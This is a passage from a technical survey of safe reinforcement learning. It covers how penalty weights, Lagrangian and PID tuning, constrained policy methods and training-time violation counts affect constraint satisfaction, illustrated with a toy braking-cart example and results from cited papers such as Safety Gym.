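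Their slowdown has a different cause, which also appears in the earlier problem of minimising (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1. The quadratic penalty makes the slope change more quickly above x = 1, so gradient descent needs a smaller step size to avoid overshooting. A common choice is 1/(2 + 2ρ), which also applies below x = 1, where the penalty is zero. Starting at x = 0, gradient descent takes 7 steps to reach the limit with ρ = 9 and 69 with ρ = 99. In the theory of Wolf and colleagues, the required number of iterations also grows in proportion to β when β is large, and the required batch size grows with β². Their experiments suggest that much less computation is needed in practice.

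In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a simulated robot arm has to reach past two pillars that it can't see. It can pass through them, but loses a fixed amount of reward for each step inside one. The pillars were 30 millimetres in radius during training, and the tests also used wider ones. The table shows how close the arm came to the training pillars and how often it reached its goal without touching a pillar.

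| Penalty per step in a pillar | Clearance (mm) | Safe success, 30 mm pillars | 40 mm pillars | 55 mm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.6 | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 9.9 | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 17.3 | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.2, plus a charge for coming close | 47.9 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

Raising the penalty 25-fold made almost no difference to the clearance. This fits the theory, because a policy that already avoids the pillars gains nothing by staying farther away. A penalty of 10 reduced collisions with the training pillars from 6.5 to 1.0 per cent of runs. But the share of runs in which the arm neither touched a pillar nor reached its goal rose from about 1 to about 9 per cent, which means that much of the improvement came from the arm failing to reach its goal. The extra clearance was also unreliable, exceeding 20 millimetres in only 3 of 10 training runs.

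The penalty for coming close to a pillar worked far better. It starts 8 centimetres from the pillar and rises smoothly towards the surface, so the agent receives it often and in small amounts, and the value function changes gradually instead of abruptly. However, the designer has to know where the pillars are during training, and the arm takes a longer path.

In preliminary runs that ended at the first collision, the arm without this extra penalty learned to collide every time rather than stand still. Most of its ordinary rewards were negative, so a collision also prevented further losses, which may explain the result.

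### Starting with a small penalty

One remedy is to let the agent learn the task first and add the penalty later. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) trains an agent on the task reward alone, then switches automatically to the full reward, which includes the constraint terms. It stores both rewards for every transition, so the agent can reuse its early experience after the switch. The method helped more when the constraint terms were weighted more heavily. In tasks where those terms hindered progress, an agent trained on the full reward from the start learned only to satisfy the constraints. The main benefit came from keeping the network weights learned in the first stage, not from reusing the stored experience.

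*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) develops the same approach for robots and finds it much less sensitive to the weights of the added terms. It works best when the agent can learn the task but the penalties interfere with the exploration needed to learn it, as with a cart that would stand still without this approach.

The drawback is that the agent violates the constraints while the penalty is low or absent. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a paper on training walking robots, points out that raising a penalty weight from nearly zero to a sufficient value takes many updates, and suggests that this delay may explain violations during learning. These violations do no harm in a simulator, but on a real machine they may make the first stage of training the most dangerous.

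The learned penalty of Nangue Tasse and colleagues also starts at zero, but it grows without a schedule. It increases as the agent discovers rewards and costs, which widen the gap between its highest and lowest value estimates. In the lava grid, this gave a good balance between failure rate and convergence time. They acknowledge that the method treats every unsafe state as equally bad and produces very cautious policies.

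The estimated penalty can also keep growing. Suppose the cart is in state (1, 2), where every action hits the wall. The state's estimated value falls towards the negative of the penalty. The algorithm uses this as the new lowest value, subtracts the highest value from it, and gets a larger penalty. If the highest value is 1, the penalty can rise by about 1 each time the state's value reaches the negative of the current penalty, until the cart stops visiting such states. The lava grid doesn't test this, because the agent can always try to move away from the lava.

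### Keeping reward and cost apart

A separate cost critic prevents the penalty from distorting the reward critic. It learns from costs of 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies the cost critic's estimates by the penalty weight only when it updates the policy. Neither critic has to fit a drop of 1,000 when the weight is 1,000, and the designer can change the weight without retraining them. Hazra and colleagues combine two critics in this way with their smooth penalty.

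But the weight still multiplies any errors in the cost critic, so with a weight of 1,000, an error of 0.01 becomes an error of 10 in the policy update. Belouadah and colleagues criticize P3O on these grounds. Its linear penalty is exact only when the weight is large enough, and they argue that a large weight can amplify errors in the gradient estimate. Separate critics help with smearing and scaling, but they don't remove the noise from rare crashes or give a cautious agent a reason to start moving.

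Li and Shi do something similar in a method without a critic. They rescale the outcome rewards and the penalties separately before adding them, so a large penalty can't shrink the task reward the way it did in the table of rescaled rewards.

### Randomness as a source of margin

Entropy regularisation, a common addition to reinforcement learning, rewards the agent for keeping its choice of actions random. The entropy of a policy in a given state is

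H = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

The policy's entropy is zero when it always picks the same action and reaches its maximum, ln n, when it picks among n actions with equal probability. The agent maximises its return plus α times the discounted sum of these entropies, where α is called the temperature.

*Viability of Future Actions* argues that an entropy bonus, together with a penalty, keeps the agent away from the boundary. A safe policy can choose at random only among safe actions. In state (11, 3), the cart can safely accelerate, coast or brake, so its entropy can be as high as ln 3, or 1.10. In (10, 3), accelerating is no longer safe, and the maximum falls to 0.69. In (7, 4), only braking is safe, and the maximum is zero. Passing through (7, 4) reduces the cart's entropy bonus by up to 1.10α on that step alone. Actions that lead towards (7, 4) also become less attractive, which reduces the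 entropy available in earlier states and spreads the effect backwards from the boundary.

In a grid world with a cliff, a higher temperature moved the most likely path further from the edge, but the agent took longer to reach its target. The paper concludes that the penalty controls the probability of failure and the temperature controls the margin.

The penalty has to grow with the temperature α to keep unsafe actions equally unlikely, because the optimal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(q/α), where q is the action's value including future entropy. If an unsafe action has a value 10 lower than a safe one, it is about 22,000 times less likely at α = 1 but only about 7 times less likely at α = 5. No finite penalty reduces the probability of an unsafe action to zero, so penalties are no longer exact under entropy regularisation. But the paper proves that a large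 enough finite penalty makes the most likely action in every viable state safe, so a designer can switch off the randomness after training and use only those actions.

The paper tested this with a simulated pendulum that started upright and failed if it tilted by more than 90 degrees. The reward drew it towards a tilt of 40 degrees, where its motor was too weak to hold it up. Agents that trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright. They also withstood much stronger random disturbances to their actions than agents trained at lower temperatures, although no disturbances had occurred in training.

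Entropy regularisation doesn't solve the problems of large penalties, because a high temperature needs a large penalty, and the paper warns that very high penalties may cause numerical instability in neural networks. Entropy regularisation can also lead back to an agent that does nothing. In a second experiment, a one-legged robot received a penalty of 500 for entering an unhealthy state, such as falling over. At higher temperatures, some agents learned a slower but more robust hop, while others stood still and collected the reward for staying healthy.

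## How many violations happen while the agent is learning?

A large enough penalty can make the optimal policy safe, but it doesn't affect the agent until the agent incurs it. Suppose the cart learns by Q-learning with a step size of 0.1, every entry in its table starts at zero, and hitting the wall has a penalty of 10. The cart keeps arriving in state (7, 4), 7 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second, and always takes the action with the highest entry. The first time, it happens to accelerate. This earns a reward of 1 for reaching the mark and leads to (2, 5), where every action hits the wall.

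The first crash lowers only the entry for the action the cart took in (2, 5). The other two actions there still have entries of zero, so the cart tries them on its next two runs and crashes both times. During these runs, the entry for accelerating in (7, 4) keeps rising because of the reward at the mark. It starts to fall on the fourth run and drops below zero on the eighth, which also ends in a crash. The cart doesn't try another action in (7, 4) until the ninth run, and if it coasts, it crashes again.

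With a penalty of 1,000, the cart stops choosing to accelerate after four crashes. Raising the penalty to a million doesn't reduce the number of crashes further, because the entry for accelerating can't fall until the cart has tried all three actions in (2, 5).

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argue in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying that action or a similar one. A penalty for coming close to the wall lets the agent learn from near misses instead of crashes, but the designer must know in advance which states are near misses. The self-adjusting penalty of Nangue Tasse and colleagues doesn't avoid the problem either, because it grows in response to accidents.

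### Two worlds that look the same

Other algorithms may need fewer crashes than this one, but none can guarantee zero without prior knowledge. Suppose the cart is rolling towards a junction too fast to stop, so it has to go left or right. A wall blocks the left branch in one possible world and the right branch in another. The two worlds are otherwise identical and the agent can't see the walls, so it goes left with the same probability q in both. It crashes with probability q in one world and 1 − q in the other, and at least one of these is 50 per cent or more. The size of the penalty makes no difference, because the agent hasn't incurred it yet.

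*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar choice the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Most theoretical work avoids the problem by assuming the agent can recover from any mistake, for example because each run starts afresh. Some papers assume the agent already knows the constraint or a safe policy. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar states. They prove that the agent's average performance can approach the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often, provided what it learns in one state carries over to similar ones.

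The agent may also have an option it knows is safe, such as leaving the cart at rest. It can then avoid every violation but may never learn to do anything useful. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that sees a new situation in each round and either acts or abstains. If it abstains, it earns 0 and does not learn what acting would have earned.

Suppose an agent faces 1,000 rounds, all in very unfamiliar situations. In one world, acting always earns 1, and in the other it always loses 999. An agent misses out on 1,000 in the first world if it never acts, and loses at least 999 in the second if it acts even once. Averaged over the two worlds, every strategy therefore falls short of the best possible total by about 500 or more. Liaw and Plaut show that a cautious agent's average shortfall per round tends to zero if some situations are close to one in which acting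 is known to help and rewards change gradually between similar situations. However, their bound grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a situation.

*Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024) proves a similar limit for agents that must be safe in every round. The agent starts with some actions known to be safe. If trying these can never confirm that any other action is safe, the agent must keep to them, and it falls short of the best safe action by at least a fixed amount in every round.

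### How many accidents are enough?

In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) accept that a model-free agent will have accidents during training and try to limit them. After training, the policy must satisfy the constraint with probability 1.

Their simplest problem is a row of machines, some of which can cause damage. The agent tries them in any order and drops a machine the first time it causes damage. If machine a causes damage with probability μₐ, the agent tries it 1/μₐ times on average before dropping it. The expected number of tries on unsafe machines, which they call the exposure, is therefore at most

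Σ 1/μₐ

where the sum covers the unsafe machines. With three unsafe machines that cause damage in 50, 10 and 1 per cent of tries, the exposure is at most 2 + 10 + 100 = 112. The agent has at most three accidents, one per machine, and never drops a safe machine by mistake.

Tolerating some damage makes learning more dangerous, because one accident no longer proves that a machine is unsafe. Suppose the limit is a 10 per cent chance of damage on each try, and the agent must have at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly dropping a machine whose risk is 5 per cent or less. The bound is then about 146 tries for each unsafe machine, so a machine just over the limit could cause about 15 accidents before the agent drops it.

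For an MDP, Castellano and colleagues use a table with an entry of 0 or −∞ for each pair of state and action. An entry becomes −∞ when the action causes damage or leads to a state where every action already has −∞. One accident is therefore enough to rule out the action that caused it, and the agent never forgets. The expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe pair is at most

(L + 1) · (|S||A|/ρ) · ln(|S||A| + 1)

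Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, L is the longest delay before the damage from an unsafe action can appear, and ρ is a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition. With 100 states, 3 actions and a delay of 4 steps, the bound is about 8,600 samples if nothing is random. If the rarest transition has a probability of 1 per cent, it is about 860,000. The paper acknowledges that the bound is loose, and the bound applies to the number of samples rather than the number of accidents.

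The proof also assumes that the agent can sample any state and action on demand. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real track it would mean starting the cart 6 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second. Requiring safety with probability 1 can also be too strict, since it would keep the cart on the wet track from ever moving.

### Why agents fail again

A low value stored in a table stays low until the agent updates that entry, but a neural network uses the same weights for many states, so updates to other states can raise it.

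Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied repeated failures in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a neural network in place of the Q-table. A DQN usually trains on a store of recent transitions. Once the agent avoids failures, the old ones gradually drop out of the store, and nothing in the data keeps the values of dangerous actions low. These values can drift upwards until the agent fails again. A larger penalty doesn't help once the transitions that contain it are gone. Keeping every transition only slows the process, because failures become an ever smaller share of the data.

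In one test problem, a player on a hill earns more reward higher up but falls off if it climbs too far. The simple rule of going down above a certain height and up below it solves the problem. A deep Q-network (DQN) soon learned a good policy, but with further training it switched to always going up, and the player fell. On the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the DQN kept failing at a constant rate.

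One remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a few steps. It trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, stored separately so that the dangerous examples aren't lost. The agent multiplies this probability by a weight λ and subtracts the result from its Q-learning target. In a task set on a hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying catastrophes more often to an ordinary DQN didn't help. In the Atari game Seaquest, the fear model raised the score, but the agent lost lives about as often as before.

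The fear model learns from the agent's failures, so it can prevent repeated failures but not the first ones. It also assumes that an optimal policy rarely comes within a few steps of a catastrophe. The cart's fastest safe route breaks this assumption because it passes through (7, 4), from which the cart could crash in two steps. The extra penalty may therefore make the cart take a slower route.

Saunders and colleagues found the same kind of relapse in the video game Pong. They defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle going near the bottom of the screen, and set a penalty larger than the highest return the agent could achieve. The agent learned to avoid most catastrophes but never stopped causing them.

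To find out why, they examined an agent whose catastrophic actions they blocked as well as penalized, and counted how often it attempted them.

| Learning | How the agent picks actions | Attempted catastrophes per game |
|---|---|---|
| On | At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.012 |
| On | Always the most likely action | 0.079 |
| Off | At random, using the policy's probabilities | 0.003 |
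| Off | Always the most likely action | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't reduce the number of catastrophic actions the agent attempted while learning, which suggests that forgetting was the main cause. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

Both experiments are about ten years old, and their failure rates may not apply to newer algorithms. But the same mechanism can affect any network that keeps learning mainly from its own recent runs.

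### Scoring the whole of training

A test of the final policy doesn't reveal how many accidents the agent had while learning it. OpenAI's *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019), which introduced a set of simulated tasks called Safety Gym, therefore also scores the cost rate:

cost rate = total cost during training / number of training steps

If each violation has a cost of 1, an agent with 10,000 violations in a million steps has a cost rate of 0.01, and one with 100 violations has a rate of 0.0001, even if both end up with the same safe policy. Ray and colleagues argue that the measure should cover everything the agent did, because they expect more training to happen in the real world, where each violation could do harm. They also object that a fixed penalty doesn't account for safety during training, even if it makes the optimal policy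 safe.

The cost rate depends on how long training lasts. An agent that commits 1,000 violations in its first 100,000 steps and none afterwards has a rate of 0.01 after those steps and 0.001 after a million, although the damage is the same. Comparisons therefore need training runs of equal length. For a machine that wouldn't survive one crash, the total number of crashes is more useful.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, raise a different objection, that the cost rate treats one long violation the same as many brief ones with the same total. In their example, two agents approach the centre of a circle and incur a cost of 1 for each step inside a forbidden zone. Both have similar total costs, but one stays in the zone for up to 8 steps in a row and the other for at most 3. Eckel and colleagues consider the longer stay more harmful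 and less informative, because the agent learns where the boundary is from brief crossings.

Their alternative is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each run, they divide the longest streak of unsafe steps by the length of the run. They then average the highest result from each batch of runs over a period of training. In a 50-step run, a streak of 8 scores 0.16 and a streak of 3 scores 0.06. They report EMCC separately for the first, middle and last thirds of training, so that early unsafe behavior is visible even if the agent is safe by the end.

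EMCC suits violations that do more harm the longer they last, such as driving above a speed limit. It is less suitable for crashes that end the run. Each such crash is a series of one step, so a crash on step 5 scores 0.2 and an identical crash on step 50 scores 0.02.

### Recent counts

Violations during training remain common in recent experiments. *CRAX* (2026) measures how far each algorithm exceeds its cost budget over the course of training. P3O, which applies a linear penalty to the average cost, learned faster than two methods with self-adjusting penalties on five of eight tasks, but it also had the largest total excess on all but one task. On a task that limits a humanoid robot's speed, P3O's average cost was more than twice the budget.

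*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) tests algorithms that limit the expected cost. The algorithms violated the constraints in 14–31 per cent of their first 200 simulated missions in one scenario and 39–60 per cent in another. In most of these training runs, the agent's reward then moved towards the reward for standing down, much like that of the cart that learns to stay at the start.

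Even a low violation rate adds up over a long training run. In *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* (2025), an ordinary policy-gradient agent violated its constraints in 460 of 10,000 runs (4.6 per cent). The same algorithm had no violations when a shield with perfect knowledge of the safe actions corrected it, but its final reward was about 18 per cent lower.

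### Does training in a simulator solve the problem?

All of these violations happened in simulation, where they harmed nobody. A designer can therefore train the agent in a simulator and put only the finished policy on the real machine. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that simulators made most of reinforcement learning's successes possible.

A policy learned in a simulator can be unsafe on the real machine if the simulator is inaccurate. Suppose the simulated cart has good brakes and the agent learns to start braking in (7, 4). With the worn brakes from the earlier example, the real cart would crash on its first run. No penalty in the simulator could have prevented this, because starting to brake in (7, 4) was safe with the simulated brakes. Training with weaker brakes would help, but the designer would have to know how weak the real ones might be.

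People are particularly hard to simulate. Saunders and colleagues point out that a simulator would need to predict how people change their behaviour in response to the AI system. Plaut and colleagues add that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet real-world situations that they never met in the laboratory.

If the agent keeps learning on the real machine, violations can happen again. Random exploratory actions can crash the cart even after the agent has learned to brake, and further training can overwrite what it learned about danger. Saunders and colleagues warn that an agent that starts with a safe policy can begin to take catastrophic actions when reinforcement learning adjusts that policy.

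The designer can switch off both learning and random actions, as in the last row of the Pong table. This works if the simulator is accurate and conditions don't change. But the agent then can't adapt when the brakes wear out. Leaving learning on would let it adapt, though it may have to crash to discover the change.

### What advance knowledge can do

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* lets the agent commit many of its violations in a learned model. The agent first acts at random on the real system, and several neural networks learn from these data to predict the next state. The agent then simulates 10 steps at a time with its current policy, starting from states it has visited on the real system. If a simulated state is unsafe, the agent receives the penalty without a real violation. About 90 per cent of the data in each update of the agent come from the model, which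 keeps improving as the agent collects real experience.

Because the engineer specifies the unsafe states, the model only has to predict the cart's distance and speed. After training on some examples of braking far from the wall, it could predict that braking from (6, 4) leads to x ≤ 0, even if its training data includes no crashes.

On four simulated robots, the method achieved similar or better returns than several model-free algorithms with a fraction of their violations. Removing the penalty from the model-based agent increased violations. Larger penalties reduced violations further but slowed the growth in reward. Some violations remained, partly because nothing in the method blocks dangerous actions on the real system. The random actions at the start can also cause accidents.

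Other methods start with different knowledge. *CAPSULE* (2026) trains its model on recorded data before the agent starts acting. It greatly reduced violations over a million steps. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) assumes that the agent already has a safe policy, which the agent switches to when the learned model is too uncertain.

In *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zhao, He and Liu eliminated training violations in their Safety Gym experiments. Their method, the implicit safe set algorithm (ISSA), checks each proposed action in a simulator and replaces it if necessary. The agent earned about 95 per cent as much reward as leading safe-learning methods. Two of those methods, one of which uses a self-adjusting penalty, still violated the constraint even when their cost limit was set to zero.

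The method needs a simulator that predicts where any action leads, so it isn't model-free in the usual sense. The title calls it model-free because it needs no equations for the robot's motion. The guarantee also requires known limits on speed, acceleration and turning, very short time steps, and at most one obstacle at a time close enough to be dangerous.

ISSA uses these limits to define a safety index, which combines the robot's distance from an obstacle with its closing speed. With the simplest choice of parameters, the robot must stay at least as far away as its closing speed multiplied by the time it needs to stop from top speed. A cart with a top speed of 5 metres per second that slows by 1 metre per second each second needs 5 seconds to stop from top speed, so when approaching a wall at 4 metres per second it must be at least 20 metres away. It could actually stop in 8 metres, so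 the rule is safe but very cautious.

A safeguard of this kind can leave the agent's own policy unsafe. If it replaces every dangerous action, the agent never experiences the consequences and may keep proposing the same actions. *Learn With Imagination* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by assigning an "imaginary" cost to each correction, equal to the difference between the safety index after the agent's proposed action and the index after the replacement.

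For the cart, the index is the stopping distance minus the distance to the wall. If the agent proposes coasting in (7, 4), the cart would reach (3, 4), 3 metres short of the distance it needs to stop. The safeguard makes it brake instead, and it reaches (4, 3) with 1 metre to spare. The imaginary cost is 4, and the agent learns from it without crashing. Training aims to reduce the expected largest imaginary cost per run to zero.

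This method, S-3PO, also had no violations during training. It needs the simulator only while the agent learns, and assumes that the simulator matches the real system exactly. After training, the policy runs without the safeguard, so avoiding the wall depends on what the neural network has learned.

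## Can the penalty be tuned automatically to meet a constraint?

A designer who accepts some risk usually has a limit in mind, such as 25 seconds of speeding per run, rather than a penalty weight. Ray and colleagues point out that no formula turns a desired level of safety into the right weight before training. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the weight is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. *CRAX* shows how much the right weight varies between tasks. Its simplest method subtracts the cost from the reward with a weight of 1 on every task, and the limit is always an average cost of 25 per run. The final average cost was 0.4 in one version of a task that limits a humanoid robot's speed, and 418 in the hardest version of a task in which a robot pushes a block past hazards.

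A limit can also stay the same when the designer doubles every reward, whereas the penalty weight has to double too. Ray and colleagues add that most safety requirements have a point beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. The designer can set the limit at that point, whereas a fixed weight keeps rewarding the agent for lowering the cost further. Several algorithms therefore take the limit from the designer and search for the weight during training.

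### A weight that follows the cost

The Lagrangian method moves the CMDP's cost limit, J_c ≤ d, into the objective alongside the expected return J_r:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The weight λ is the Lagrange multiplier. If a policy's cost exceeds the limit d, the minimisation can raise λ without bound, so that policy cannot be the solution. Otherwise only the return counts, because the minimisation sets λ to zero when the cost is below d, and the penalty is zero for any λ when the cost equals d.

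In practice, the agent alternates between two updates. It improves its policy using the reward r − λc, as it would with a fixed penalty. It then measures the average cost of its recent runs and adjusts the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

Suppose the cart runs on a long track for 100 seconds per run and may spend an average of up to 25 of them above the speed limit. Each second of speeding earns it 1 extra point, so the correct weight is 1. Speeding raises the cart's score after the penalty at any lower weight and reduces it at any higher one. At the start, the cart speeds for 75 seconds per run and λ is 0. As a simple model of learning, suppose each policy update changes the time spent speeding by 20(1 − λ) seconds, rounded to the nearest second, with the total kept between 0 and 100. The table shows the first 11 updates with η = 0.02.

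| Update | Seconds of speeding per run | Difference from the limit | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | +50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 75 | +50 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 55 | +30 | 2.60 |
| 4 | 23 | −2 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 0 | −25 | 2.06 |
| 6 | 0 | −25 | 1.56 |
| 7 | 0 | −25 | 1.06 |
| 8 | 0 | −25 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 9 | −16 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 24 | −1 | 0.22 |
| 11 | 40 | +15 | 0.52 |

The cart first meets the limit at update 4, but by then λ has accumulated the violations of the first three updates and is more than twice the correct value. The cart keeps slowing down until it doesn't speed at all, which loses 25 points per run that the limit would have allowed. λ doesn't drop below 1 until update 8. It then keeps falling while the cart is under the limit, so λ is far too low when the cart reaches the limit again.

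Belouadah and colleagues call this delay the dual-lag effect. A smaller step size doesn't remove it. With η = 0.002, λ would not pass 1 until the eighth update, and from the third update onwards the cart would speed for the whole of every run. The starting value of λ matters too. In their experiments with PPO-Lagrangian, which combines this update with PPO, a large initial λ often made the policy too cautious, while a small one could lead to long violations or oscillating costs.

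### Correcting the weight sooner

Apart from the floor at zero, λ is simply η times the sum of all past differences from the limit. Control engineers call this integral control. A PID controller, the kind that keeps an oven at a set temperature, combines the integral with two other terms:

λ = max(0, K_P e + K_I Σe + K_D Δe)

Here e is J_c − d, Δe is its latest change, and the three K values are gains that the designer chooses. The proportional term K_P e responds to the current violation and disappears when the violation does. The derivative term K_D Δe responds to the trend. At update 10 in the table, the cart is still within its limit, but its speeding has jumped from 9 to 24 seconds, so a derivative term would raise λ before the cart crosses the limit. In *CRAX*, the PID version violated the limit less during training than the plain Lagrangian version on every task where either version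 violated it.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) computes a new penalty weight at each update, so past violations can't inflate it. The weight comes from solving for the policy change that would increase the return the most while keeping the predicted cost within d and the new policy close to the old one. If no nearby policy is predicted to meet the limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step that only reduces the cost.

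CPO's predictions can be wrong because they are straight-line approximations based on sampled runs. If the cart speeds for 24 seconds per run and the next update adds 5 seconds instead of the predicted 1, the new policy exceeds the limit. CPO also has to estimate how sensitive the policy is to each of its parameters, so its updates take a lot of computation for large networks.

P3O (penalized proximal policy optimization) uses the linear penalty κ max(0, J_c − d). In the cart example, any weight κ above 1 gives the right result, because the cart gains from speeding for up to 25 seconds and loses from every second after that. A weight of 2.56 would work here, though it kept the cart from speeding at all in the Lagrangian method. In general, κ must be at least as large as the correct Lagrange multiplier. The designer doesn't know that value either, but doesn't have to match it exactly.

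Hazra and colleagues state the same condition for IP3O, their 2025 successor to P3O. IP3O adds a small bonus for staying below the limit, and this bonus makes the condition insufficient. In the earlier one-variable example, the correct multiplier is 2, and any larger weight makes IP3O too cautious. The paper's bound on the worst-case error also grows with the weight.

CSPO, the algorithm by Belouadah and colleagues, adds its quadratic penalty to the Lagrangian update, so part of the correction acts immediately. The effective weight is

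λ + αw max(0, J_c − d)

where α sets how strongly the algorithm responds to a violation. The factor w is small when a slight change in the policy would change the cost a lot, which prevents the correction from overshooting. Once the average cost is back within the limit, the correction is zero, so it can't make the policy too cautious later, as an inflated λ does.

### When every policy scores the same

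The Lagrangian method relies on strong duality, a property of CMDPs which guarantees that, for some penalty, at least one policy solves both the penalized problem and the constrained one. Massiani and colleagues use a two-state example to show why this guarantee isn't enough.

An agent in a safe state can stay there, which earns nothing, or leave, which earns 1 and leads to failure one step later. The discount factor is 0.1, so leaving carries a discounted risk of 0.1. The designer allows a discounted risk of at most 0.01, so the best policy leaves with probability 0.1. If failure has a penalty of p, a policy that leaves with probability θ has a penalized return of θ(1 − 0.1p).

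| Probability of leaving | Discounted risk | Return with p = 9 | Return with p = 10 | Return with p = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |

With any penalty below 10, the optimal policy always leaves, which carries ten times the permitted risk. With any penalty above 10, the optimal policy never leaves and gives up reward that the limit allows. Only a penalty of 10 is correct, but then every policy has a penalized return of zero, so all policies tie. An algorithm that solves the penalized problem perfectly may then produce the right policy, an over-cautious one, or one that exceeds the risk limit.

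The correct penalty doesn't depend on the limit either. If the designer halves the limit on risk to 0.005, the correct probability of leaving drops to 0.05, but the correct penalty is still 10. The penalty therefore doesn't specify how much risk the designer accepts.

These figures cover only the agent's first choice. If an agent that stays can still leave later, the right probability becomes about 9 per cent per step, but 10 is still the only correct penalty.

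Adjusting λ during training doesn't resolve the tie. Suppose the agent always finds the best policy for the current λ. While λ is below 10, the agent always leaves and exceeds the limit by 0.09, so λ rises by 0.09η per update. While λ is above 10, the agent never leaves, and λ falls by 0.01η per update. In the long run, the agent never leaves in nine out of ten updates and always leaves in the other. The average risk across these updates is exactly 0.01, but no single policy has that risk, and the designer normally deploys only one. A policy that changes gradually can leave with a probability between 0 and 1, but at λ = 10 all such probabilities have the same penalized return, including the 0.1 that would meet the limit exactly.

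A penalty on the average excess, like P3O's, breaks the tie. With a weight above 10, the penalized return increases until θ reaches 0.1 and then decreases. At λ = 10, CSPO's correction rules out every policy that leaves with a probability above 0.1, but the policies from 0 to 0.1 remain tied. Both methods have to estimate the average risk from samples, so neither would hit 0.1 exactly in practice.

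The problem disappears when the limit is zero. The right policy is then never to leave, and any penalty above 10 makes it the only optimal policy, in line with the threshold theorem for deterministic systems. The zero-risk problem is an ordinary decision problem restricted to the viability kernel, and Massiani and colleagues point out that such a problem always has a deterministic optimal policy. A non-zero limit may require a randomised policy, which a penalty can produce only by making a safe action and an unsafe one equally attractive.

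### What a limit of 25 allows

The methods above all limit an average. Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run, and many later papers have used the same number. An agent can meet this limit and still commit 250,000 violations over 10 million steps of training.

The same limit can also be stricter on some tasks than on others. *CRAX* applies a limit of 25 to runs of 200 to 2,000 steps. If each violating step counts as 1 toward the limit, violations are allowed on one step in 8 in the shortest runs and one in 80 in the longest.

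A limit of this kind is therefore not a state constraint, although the literature sometimes describes it as one. For example, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, write that a CMDP requires the policy to remain within a set of safe outcomes at all times, which is true only when the limit is zero.

With a limit of zero, the Lagrangian update for the penalty weight becomes λ ← λ + ηJ_c. Costs are never negative, so λ never falls. Every accident during exploration raises it permanently, even if the agent later learns to avoid that accident. λ can grow so large that the agent learns to stand still.

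### Safety Gym in 2019

Ray and colleagues tested these methods on 18 simulated tasks. Three robots (a simple point robot, a car and a four-legged walker) each had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards, at two levels of difficulty. The layout changed at random for every run. The point robot and the car trained for 10 million steps and the walker for 100 million, with three random seeds per task.

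The table shows averages over all 18 tasks, relative to PPO trained without a constraint. TRPO is an older policy-gradient algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy, and CPO is based on it. Excess cost is how much the final policy's average cost exceeded 25.

| Algorithm | Return | Excess cost | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
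| TRPO, no constraint | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO exceeded the limit on almost every task, while the Lagrangian methods came close to meeting it. The original CPO paper had found the opposite. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to errors in its approximations and infer that their tasks were harder than earlier ones. They left out a learned failure predictor that the original paper had used, and they tuned every algorithm by hand, so the comparison may not show CPO at its best.

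The Lagrangian methods were safer but lost two-thirds or more of the return. On the walker, they reached 0 and 5 per cent of unconstrained PPO's return, although PPO and TRPO both learned to walk when trained without the costs. CPO reached 55 per cent, but its excess cost was slightly higher than PPO's.

Massiani and colleagues cite this benchmark as evidence that penalties work in practice. But their theorem covers fixed penalties and a limit of zero, while the benchmark used self-adjusting penalties and a limit of 25.

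### Results from 2026

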